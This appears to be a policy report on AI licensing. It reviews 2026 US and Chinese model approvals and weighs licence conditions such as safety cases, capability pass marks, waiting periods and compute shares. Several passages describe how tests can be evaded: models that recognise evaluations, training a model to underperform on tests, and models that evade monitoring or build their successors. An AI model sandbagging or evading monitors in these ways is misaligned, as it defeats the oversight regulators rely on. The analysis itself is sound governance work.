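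The time it took to approve reactors, drugs and airliners is no guide to how long AI approval should take. Drug trials are slow largely because patients take time to recover or fall ill, while a developer can run a million simulated conversations without that wait. Making AI tests last as long as drug trials would not by itself make them as reliable, because a model that can detect a test in the first week can still detect it two years later.

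## What have governments' approvals of AI models done so far?

The United States and China have both made AI companies wait for official approval before releasing a model. The two known waits in the United States were in the summer of 2026 and lasted two to three weeks each. China has required approval for public chatbots since August 2023. Neither government has required permission to train a model, so both cases are much better evidence about requiring approval for release than about requiring it for training.

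### A voluntary framework

The American interventions followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill alarmed the White House. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but he cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a new version on 2 June. It offered the government up to 30 days with a new model, though officials had earlier considered 90, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

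Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on hacking ability, not on training compute, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological weapons would not be covered.

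Developers can ask whether a model they are still building will be covered. If it will, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually gets a model only after those partners do, so ordinary customers can wait longer than 30 days. Suppose Tamarisk, the invented developer, gives the government 30 days and then its partners another 30. This delays the public release by 60 days if Tamarisk would otherwise have released the model at once, or by 30 days if it needed the first month for its own final tests anyway.

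The order did not itself delay any models, because participation is voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, but by then the government had already held back models from two companies.

### The models that Anthropic withdrew

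Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable model, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to block Fable for everyone. Citing Axios, it reports that officials acted because they had failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the models and believed that a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, could give unapproved users Fable's full hacking ability. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

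On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks and The Next Web roughly three.

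The controls ended two days before the executive order's deadline for several agencies to strengthen their cyber defences. The timing fits the official's explanation, but it doesn't show whether the controls ended because of the government's stronger defences or Anthropic's new safeguards. After Fable's return, some users complained that it had become worse. Tighter safeguards can make a model worse, but such complaints are weak evidence.

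The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. No other American step is known to have restricted internal use. Any foreign engineer who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for research would have had to work without them for up to 18 days. The effect on research depends on how many such engineers there were and how well older models could replace the new ones, neither of which Transformer reports.

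### GPT-5.6 and the secret rules

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that people had wondered since 12 June whether the government was singling out Anthropic or would treat the whole industry the same way. OpenAI's next launch showed that Anthropic was not being singled out. OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials.

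Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government's request therefore delayed access for OpenAI's other customers by at least 12 days. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

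OpenAI's wait didn't follow the procedure in the executive order, under which the government gets a model before trusted partners do. The agencies had not yet finished the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

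People outside the process cannot tell how many days the August framework has added to later releases. If a developer gave officials a finished model in September and announced it only in October, its customers would not know they had waited. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 delay from press leaks, which OpenAI then confirmed.

### The White House accord

By September the government had a different worry, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told agencies the same day to adopt "super intelligence" as their term for AI.

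The accord is one page long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies agreed that auditors would assess whether their systems work as designed. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither account mentions a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, or a requirement to get permission before training or releasing a model.

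A government task force on AI began work in October and told companies to report incidents of models misbehaving (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had set no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

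These pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline. Tamarisk could hire an auditor on 30 December, release a new model on 2 January and receive the first audit report in the summer. Such an audit would not delay the release, though it might still uncover a problem that leads the company to change its plans.

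### Did any of this slow training?

| Step, all in 2026 | What it held back | For how long | Evidence that training slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing directly | 0 days | None found |
| Export controls, 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | None found, but foreign staff lost access to both models |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Broad release of GPT-5.6 | At least 12 days | None found |
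| Unpublished framework, August | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
| Accord, 29 September | Nothing directly | 0 days | None found |

The Center for American Progress gives a detailed account of the summer's events, but it covers only access to finished models, not training. RANE warned in late June that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but this was a forecast made when the restrictions were two weeks old.

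A real slowdown could also be too small to see. Suppose a developer releases a new generation of models every six months, and a 19-day stoppage delays the next one by the full 19 days. The interval grows by about a tenth, which outsiders could not distinguish from the effect of an ordinary problem with a training run. OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in testing by September, and Anthropic had Mythos 5.2 by November. The summer's events did not stop either company's work, but much of the training for those models may have been under way before June.

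The waits could have slowed training indirectly by costing the companies money. If a new model brought Tamarisk $20 billion a year, a 19-day wait would cost it about $1 billion, minus whatever customers spent on its older models instead. A company short of cash might then buy fewer chips, while one that could easily borrow would probably carry on as planned.

### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the June request "voluntarily", but it had just seen what happened to a company that refused. An article in the legal publication Lawfare uses the same description, but Adam Conner wrote both pieces, so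 they count as one opinion.

Other writers independently reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, recalls predicting when Trump signed the order that its voluntary testing would become involuntary preapproval. Transformer says the government should be able to block dangerous models, but calls these interventions "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

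The administration says it opposes AI regulation and works with companies by agreement. It can cite the executive order's clause disclaiming licensing and the accord that the companies signed. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On this view, the June export controls dealt with a specific security problem in two models and ended when Anthropic fixed it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that their talks had made "significant progress".

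This account is hard to accept for June and July. The Next Web describes the export controls as a licence requirement, and they made it illegal for Anthropic to give foreigners access without permission. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because no published order stopped OpenAI from releasing it, but OpenAI still waited for officials to decide, as a company that needs a licence must. The threat of an export order worked much like a licensing law, but without the deadlines and published standards that a law could provide.

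The claim is weaker for the months since August. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether developers still wait for the government's approval before each release or share models with officials and launch on their own schedule. Several bills in Congress would replace the practice with written rules. The courts would have to decide whether the President could lawfully require approval without such a law.

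### China's approvals

China has a longer record and a formal procedure. In July 2023, seven agencies led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued interim rules for generative AI that took effect on 15 August. A company must do a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The rules exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so training and internal use need no approval under them.

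China's filing requirement for AI models is a licence in substance, though not officially a permit. Officials test a model before they accept the filing, and the company has to wait until they do. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the result as veto power over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may output. It warns that American vetting could develop in the same way.

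A technical standard from February 2024 shows what Chinese officials look for. The company asks its model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as calls to overthrow the government, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could meet the standard and still be very good at hacking.

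The search company Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users on 16 March 2023. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, the same day several competitors opened theirs. That was 168 days after the introduction but only 16 days after the rules took effect. Regulators did not cause the whole delay, since Baidu was also still improving an unfinished product and upgraded the underlying model to Ernie 3.5 in June.

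The CAC counted 64 approved services by the end of 2023, 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 600 in 2025. Many of these are specialised services from banks, hospitals or local governments, so the count is a poor measure of how many frontier models China has. The published lists omit rejected services and waiting times. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months.

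Chinese models improved rapidly under this system. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared the best American and Chinese models on standard tests. At the end of 2023, the American lead was 17.5 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge and 24.3 points on a mathematics test. A year later, the leads were 0.3 and 1.6 points. Part of the narrowing occurred because American models were approaching full marks and had little room left to improve. But more recent evidence also suggests rapid Chinese progress. The UK's AI Security Institute placed two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks.

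Approval before release therefore did not prevent fast progress, but it is unclear from the record whether progress would have been faster without it. American limits on chip exports held Chinese developers back during the same years. Other things helped them, including foreign laboratories' published methods and the chance to learn from those laboratories' models. It is also easier to catch up with a leader than to advance at the same speed while leading.

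### From release to training

The American and Chinese reviews were all parallel reviews, meaning that developers could keep working on their next model during the review. A gate on training would require a serial review, which must end before developers may start or continue work on the next model. Meanwhile, their chips may sit idle or be used for smaller experiments. The speed of progress under parallel reviews therefore can't be used to predict the speed under serial reviews.

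The two cases show that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, even without an AI agency or a new law, and that a large developer will comply. They also show that officials can reach a decision within weeks when a powerful company presses them. But in each case officials were judging a finished model that they could test. Before a training run, they could examine only a plan, a forecast of the model's abilities and the developer's security measures, and neither country's experience shows how long that would take.

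Requiring approval before release can also affect training, because a developer will avoid training a model that it expects officials to reject. China's standard, for example, requires companies to sample each source of training data and bars them from using a source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Such a condition changes what the model learns, but it doesn't limit how large a model the developer can train or how soon.

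For 18 days, Anthropic's foreign employees were barred from its two best models, which is the closest either country has come to testing a limit on AI research itself. Outsiders could learn from this only if they knew how much those employees got done with and without the models, which Anthropic could probably work out from its own records.

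## Which licence conditions would change what developers train?

A licence condition binds if a developer must change the size, date, method or use of a training run to keep its licence. A condition that only adds paperwork, however much, does not bind. Suppose Tamarisk, the invented developer, plans to start a run on 100,000 chips in March, train on every scientific paper it can get, and use the finished model for AI research in June. A condition binds Tamarisk if it forces a smaller run, a later start, different data or training methods, or a later date for using the model in research.

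Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule can slow AI development only by reducing an input, such as computing or labour, or by imposing a safeguard that makes a company use its inputs less efficiently. A licence condition that does neither may still give the government useful information, but it will not delay the next model.

Licence conditions affect only the training runs that the law covers. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). S. 2938 and the July FRONTIER Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, so even the strictest condition in either bill might not have applied to those runs. Everything below assumes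 that the law covers Tamarisk's run.

The most detailed recent proposal from a developer contains conditions of both kinds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it in-house.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, must test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
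4. A much stronger model has to wait before it may help build later ones.
5. Government sets capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching gains in safety and security.

If government could not refuse permission, the first three elements would mostly produce documents. Amodei wants government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, which could make the tests and assessments binding. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

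### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities and risks they will watch for and how test results will affect their decisions. Since Tamarisk writes its own framework, it can choose thresholds it doesn't expect to reach and promise safeguards it has already built. A duty to follow the framework would constrain Tamarisk only if it later wanted to break a promise and the law stopped it from rewriting the framework first. An agency could prevent this by setting the thresholds itself, which would make the framework a test that Tamarisk has to pass.

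Incident reports describe things that have already happened. If one of Tamarisk's models breaks into another company's computers, Tamarisk can report the break-in within 72 hours and continue its next training run. It can also report fewer incidents by defining "incident" narrowly or not looking very hard for them. A precise definition, protection for employees who report, and evaluators inside the company would make underreporting harder. Reports could also lead to a binding condition later if they showed that several incidents resulted from the same training method.

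An audit without a pass mark has a similar weakness. If the auditor concludes that Tamarisk's plan is reckless, Tamarisk can publish the finding and start in March anyway. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this objection to Amodei's comparison of outside monitoring with bank supervision. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. Unless the agency chose the auditor, Tamarisk could also hire the most lenient one it could find.

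Lawsuits could give developers more reason to act on these documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as arguing that a company that obeys a safety law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. If an auditor had warned Tamarisk about a flaw and Tamarisk trained the model anyway, an injured person's lawyer would show the warning to a jury. That prospect might lead Tamarisk to fix the flaw before training, though probably only if it expected a large claim from a plaintiff who could trace the harm to the model.

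### Release tests and foreseeable refusals

A finished model will nearly always pass a release test if the developer may keep adjusting it until it does. If Tamarisk's model gives too much help with pathogens when staff first test it, the company can add a filter that blocks such questions and test again. The filter protects the public from misuse, but the underlying model is the same, and Tamarisk's own researchers can use it without the filter. Officials worried about theft should test the unfiltered model too, because a thief would run it without the filter.

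Even so, a release test can change training when the developer can foresee a refusal. Suppose the test covers the unfiltered model, and a refusal would cost Tamarisk $1.5 billion. Leaving biology papers out of the training data would make the model slightly less useful and lose $60 million in sales, but it would cut the chance of refusal from 10 percent to 1 percent. The expected loss from refusal would fall from $150 million to $15 million, which is worth far more than the lost sales, so Tamarisk would leave the papers out before any official had seen the model. If the chance of refusal with the papers were only 2 percent, leaving them out would reduce the expected loss by just $15 million, and Tamarisk would keep them.

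The pass rate of a release test is a poor guide to whether the test changes what developers train. If every developer designs its models to pass, the agency will refuse almost none of them, and the test will look like a formality even though it has changed every training run. Drug companies adapted to trial requirements in a similar way, by doing less research on cancers that needed long trials. An agency would have to look at what developers dropped from their plans to find out whether the test affected training.

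Refusing release would also cost Tamarisk less than its whole investment, because it could still use the model in-house or sell smaller models trained on its outputs. If the agency could refuse internal use as well, Tamarisk might lose nearly everything it had spent on the run, so it would take even a much smaller chance of refusal seriously.

### A safety case before the run

If the law required a safety case before training, Tamarisk would have to argue that it could train and keep the planned model without unacceptable danger. With no model to test yet, it would rely on results from earlier models, a forecast of what the new one would be able to do, and a description of its security and monitoring. If officials rejected the argument, Tamarisk would have to shrink the training run, postpone it or choose a safer method.

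The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, considers a form of risk limit the best regime in the long term. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that independent assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and that the government set a maximum. Their example would keep each company's existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) below 1 percent a month. That is very permissive, since it would allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year. The advantage of a risk limit is that it gives developers flexibility. A developer could stay within the limit by adopting a safer training method, even one that used ten times as much computing, and could go faster when it had good evidence of safety.

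The weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate such a risk reliably. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), also published by the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody could make a compelling case today, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Officials would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. The company would then continue as before, but with official approval. Officials might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

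Westover gives other reasons not to wait for a failed safety case before slowing down. A developer that plans to stop at the last moment may find that it can't stop as quickly as it expected. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. If bad behaviour in a test can halt a project, developers also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly.

Westover is probably right that Tamarisk could satisfy a weak agency with a long and well-written document. But officials who can't judge a risk sometimes delay approval, as FDA officials were long inclined to do. The same safety case might therefore pass easily under one administration and fail under the next, so how much the condition constrains developers would depend on who runs the agency.

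An agency could make a hollow case harder to write by demanding predictions it can check. Tamarisk might have to forecast what the model's hacking score will be halfway through the run, and stop if the real score is much higher. This would catch a bad forecast, but officials would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

### Security before training

Amodei's principles include a risk assessment that covers security. A stricter condition would forbid a training run until the developer's security met a standard. This might postpone Tamarisk's run from March to September.

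Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The company said that no incident had caused the delay and that it might extend it. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, using its own models for much of the search. A frontier developer can evidently postpone a large training run for security, but when the delay is voluntary, the developer can set its own standard for when it is ready to start.

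The cheapest way to meet a vague standard is to protect only what the inspector will look at. Tamarisk could lock up the weights but leave its training methods on ordinary office computers, where a spy could copy them and use them to build the model elsewhere. Westover points out that poor security could let others steal a developer's algorithms even if the developer never releases or even builds a dangerous model. The agency could respond by hiring skilled attackers to attempt something specific, such as copying a dummy weight file and a set of secret training notes. It would have to repeat the test after the training run began. Even then, a team's failure to break in during one month would give only limited assurance that a foreign intelligence service could not do it over several years.

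Meeting the security requirement delays the first training run under the new rule much more than later ones, because Tamarisk can reuse the defences it has built. The delay also sets back progress less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller machines while they wait. The September run would start late but would benefit from six more months of research.

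### A pass mark with the power to stop

A pass mark sets a result that a model must achieve, or an ability it must not have, before the developer may continue. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended company network without help, the agency might forbid its use and further training until the developer has installed certain safeguards. Under Amodei's fifth principle, thresholds like this could stop training and internal use as well as release.

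Such a condition could lead Tamarisk to leave out data on hacking, pause training partway to build the safeguards, or train a smaller model that stays below the line. How many developers it binds depends on where the agency draws the line. If the line is far above any planned model, no developer has to do anything, but if it is just above the best existing model, the leading developer may have to stop while others continue.

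Tamarisk could try to pass by submitting an early version that has not yet learned the skill, by denying testers its best software tools, or by training the model to do badly on tests it recognises. The agency would need secret tests and access to the final version. Evaluators inside the company could check that the model they test is the one employees use, and could give it extra training to see whether a hidden skill appears. These measures would not fully solve the problem, because many models can detect when they are being tested.

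Another difficulty is the supply of suitable tests. Developers justify releasing a model partly by pointing to tests it fails, because those failures put an upper limit on the risk. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that such tests are running out as models improve. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had already concluded in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected.

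When a model passes every available test of a dangerous skill, the tests no longer show how far its ability extends. The licensing decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Tamarisk must prove that the model is below the danger threshold, it has no test left that could do so, and the agency should refuse the licence. If the agency must prove that the model is above the threshold, it may be unable to. If the statute doesn't say who bears the burden, the same test results could lead to either a halt or an approval.

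In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls under such a regime, but still wants government to have the power to stop a model, because the alternative is to trust each company to assess the dangers of its own work.

### A wait before a model may help build the next

Amodei's waiting period applies to the use of a finished model. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies already use models to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, so Amodei wanted a rule that separates this routine help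 from uncontrolled self-improvement.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Safety and security staff can use a new model during the 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly short, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

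A wait of 60 to 90 days constrains developers only moderately, because their researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Suppose Tamarisk finishes a better model every six months. Without a rule, its researchers' best model is always between zero and six months old. Under a 60-day wait, it is between two and eight months old. This sets them back somewhat, but they always have AI to work with.

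A longer wait restricts developers more. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed letting companies use a model for AI research only once it had been finished for perhaps nine months. Tamarisk's researchers would then use a model between nine and fifteen months old, and would usually have at least one newer model they could not use. This would also delay the day a model was capable enough to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. Westover suggests a six-month lag or, more severely, a ban on using any model made after January 2026. A fixed date becomes more restrictive every month because the permitted models fall further behind, whereas a rolling lag lets them improve.

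Tamarisk could weaken a waiting period by releasing improvements in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly" better than the last. To stop this, the agency could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a full wait. Tamarisk could also have the new model write training data or corrections for an older, permitted one, so the rule would have to cover a model's outputs too. Finally, it could call the work safety research. Some safety work does make models more useful, so an exemption for it needs limits.

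Enforcement depends on knowing what employees ask the model to do. Lifland and colleagues note that auditors would have to tell which interactions with a model help to automate AI research. An engineer who asks for help with a slow program may be working on the billing system or the next training run. Auditors could sample the logs, but they would have to understand the company's work well enough to recognize which requests contribute to AI research.

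### Minimum shares of computing

Another way to slow research is to make companies use their chips for something else. Lifland and colleagues suggest that developers spend at least 70 percent of their computing on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety work that they publish, leaving 5 percent or less for everything else. The strictest version would require 100 percent for customers, which would amount to a pause. Lifland and colleagues regard that version as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

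Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a made-up developer that uses 64 percent of its computing for research that improves capabilities and 19 percent for customers. If Tamarisk divided its 100,000 chips the same way, the August minimums would cut its capabilities research from 64,000 chips to at most 5,000. It could do far fewer experiments, and a large run would take many times longer. It would also have to devote nearly four times as much computing to customers, which would mean lowering its prices, finding new uses or switching off chips. Larsen and Dean also show a milder split, which would leave 19 percent for capabilities research.

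A minimum share doesn't limit the total. If Tamarisk doubled its number of chips and could find customers for most of them, the amount of computing in its 5 percent would double too. Westover mentions fixed limits instead, such as zero or 10 percent of a company's computing at the end of 2026, which would not rise as the company grew.

Tamarisk might try to evade the rule by hiding some of its chips, by "selling" computing to a friendly company that does AI research on its behalf, or by training its next model on conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean propose that developers log every job, including who ran it, which chips, model and data it used, and whether the results go into training. AI classifiers and human staff would sort the jobs, and an independent auditor would check the totals that the company publishes. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research,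 even if it also improved safety. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are hard to classify and that they aren't very confident in any single detail.

Under a simpler test from Lifland and colleagues for the safety share, the company would have to publish all the code and results, with few exceptions, so auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety. Tamarisk would have little reason to use this computing to develop a valuable new training method, because its rivals could read about it. But if it did discover one, foreign competitors could read about it too.

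Limits on computing also become less effective as methods become more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing better rather than having more of it. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government regularly measure models' capabilities and raise the minimum shares if progress remains too fast.

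### Limits tied to measured capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would change over time and that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as nobody has put a number on the limits or said which safeguards would be enough. Once an agency had set both, the plan would work like a pass mark that rises in steps.

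OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that was not in its training data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is lower when it gives higher probabilities, on average, to the pieces that actually follow. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has been below 0.8 for OpenAI's more recent models. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8.

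A limit on loss would be an unusually direct licence condition. Tamarisk's engineers can measure loss throughout the training run, and if the limit were 0.75, they would have to stop training when loss fell to 0.75. The limit would also cover gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Four days after the OpenAI proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer published a reply and the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

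The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from a combined measure of capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
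| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss set between the values for GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, so a regulator that looked only at loss would have missed a gain of 22 points.

Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could cheat by changing the training method so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Companies normally want a low loss, so they have had little reason to perfect such tricks, but a legal limit would give them one. An agency could reduce cheating by measuring loss itself on secret text. It could also give a copy of the model a little more ordinary training and see whether the loss drops suspiciously fast. Going by Kaplan's figures, the agency would probably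 have to test the finished model's abilities in any case.

Finally, a limit on pretraining could backfire by pushing companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

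These are better reasons not to rely on loss alone than to ignore it. Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, and to combine these measures with Amodei's waiting period. A developer would find it harder to cheat on all the measures at once than on one. But there is no established way to measure a model's ability to evade monitoring or its effect on the speed of AI research, and a developer could avoid a limit on overall capability by training its model to do badly on the tests. The SAFE AI Act's clause on bounds to growth, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's most important feature, would leave such questions to the agency.

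### How the conditions compare

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argued in November that nobody had yet worked out what slowing AI would mean in practice, and that without this work politicians would turn to a flawed version. Some crude rules could start soon. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already make companies slow down with little preparation, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. The table ranks the conditions from most to least binding, assuming that the agency enforces them and uses the numbers their supporters suggest or, where they suggest none, a limit close to the level of the best existing models.

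| Condition | How much it would bind | How easily officials could verify it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing (70 and 25 percent) | Very strongly: research computing falls by about nine tenths | Hard: auditors must sort every large job and find hidden chips | Crude version soon; auditing method still a draft |
| Pass mark with power to stop training and internal use | Strongly for the leader | Hard: models recognise tests, and difficult tests are running out | Some tests exist, but no agreed limits |
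| Nine-month lag before a model may do AI research | Strongly where AI does much of the research | Hard: depends on reading internal logs | Simple to write; monitoring needs work |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Strongly for pretraining, not for reinforcement learning | Easy to measure, but easy to game | Two companies have published figures; no agreed limit |
| Security standard before training | Strongly for the first run, then weakly | Moderate: hired attackers can find failures but can't prove success | Voluntary delay at Anthropic; protection against foreign states not ready |
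| Safety case before a large run | Unpredictable: depends on the officials | Hard: no reliable way to estimate the risk | Not ready as the main gate |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Moderately: researchers use a slightly older model | Hard, for the same reason as the longer lag | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Test before release | Weakly, unless the developer expects a refusal | Moderate: officials have a finished model to examine | In use, informally |
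| Audit without a pass mark | Very weakly | Easy to confirm that it took place | Companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Published framework and incident reports | Very weakly | Easy for documents, harder for unreported incidents | Already law in some states |

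## How much would a licence condition slow progress?

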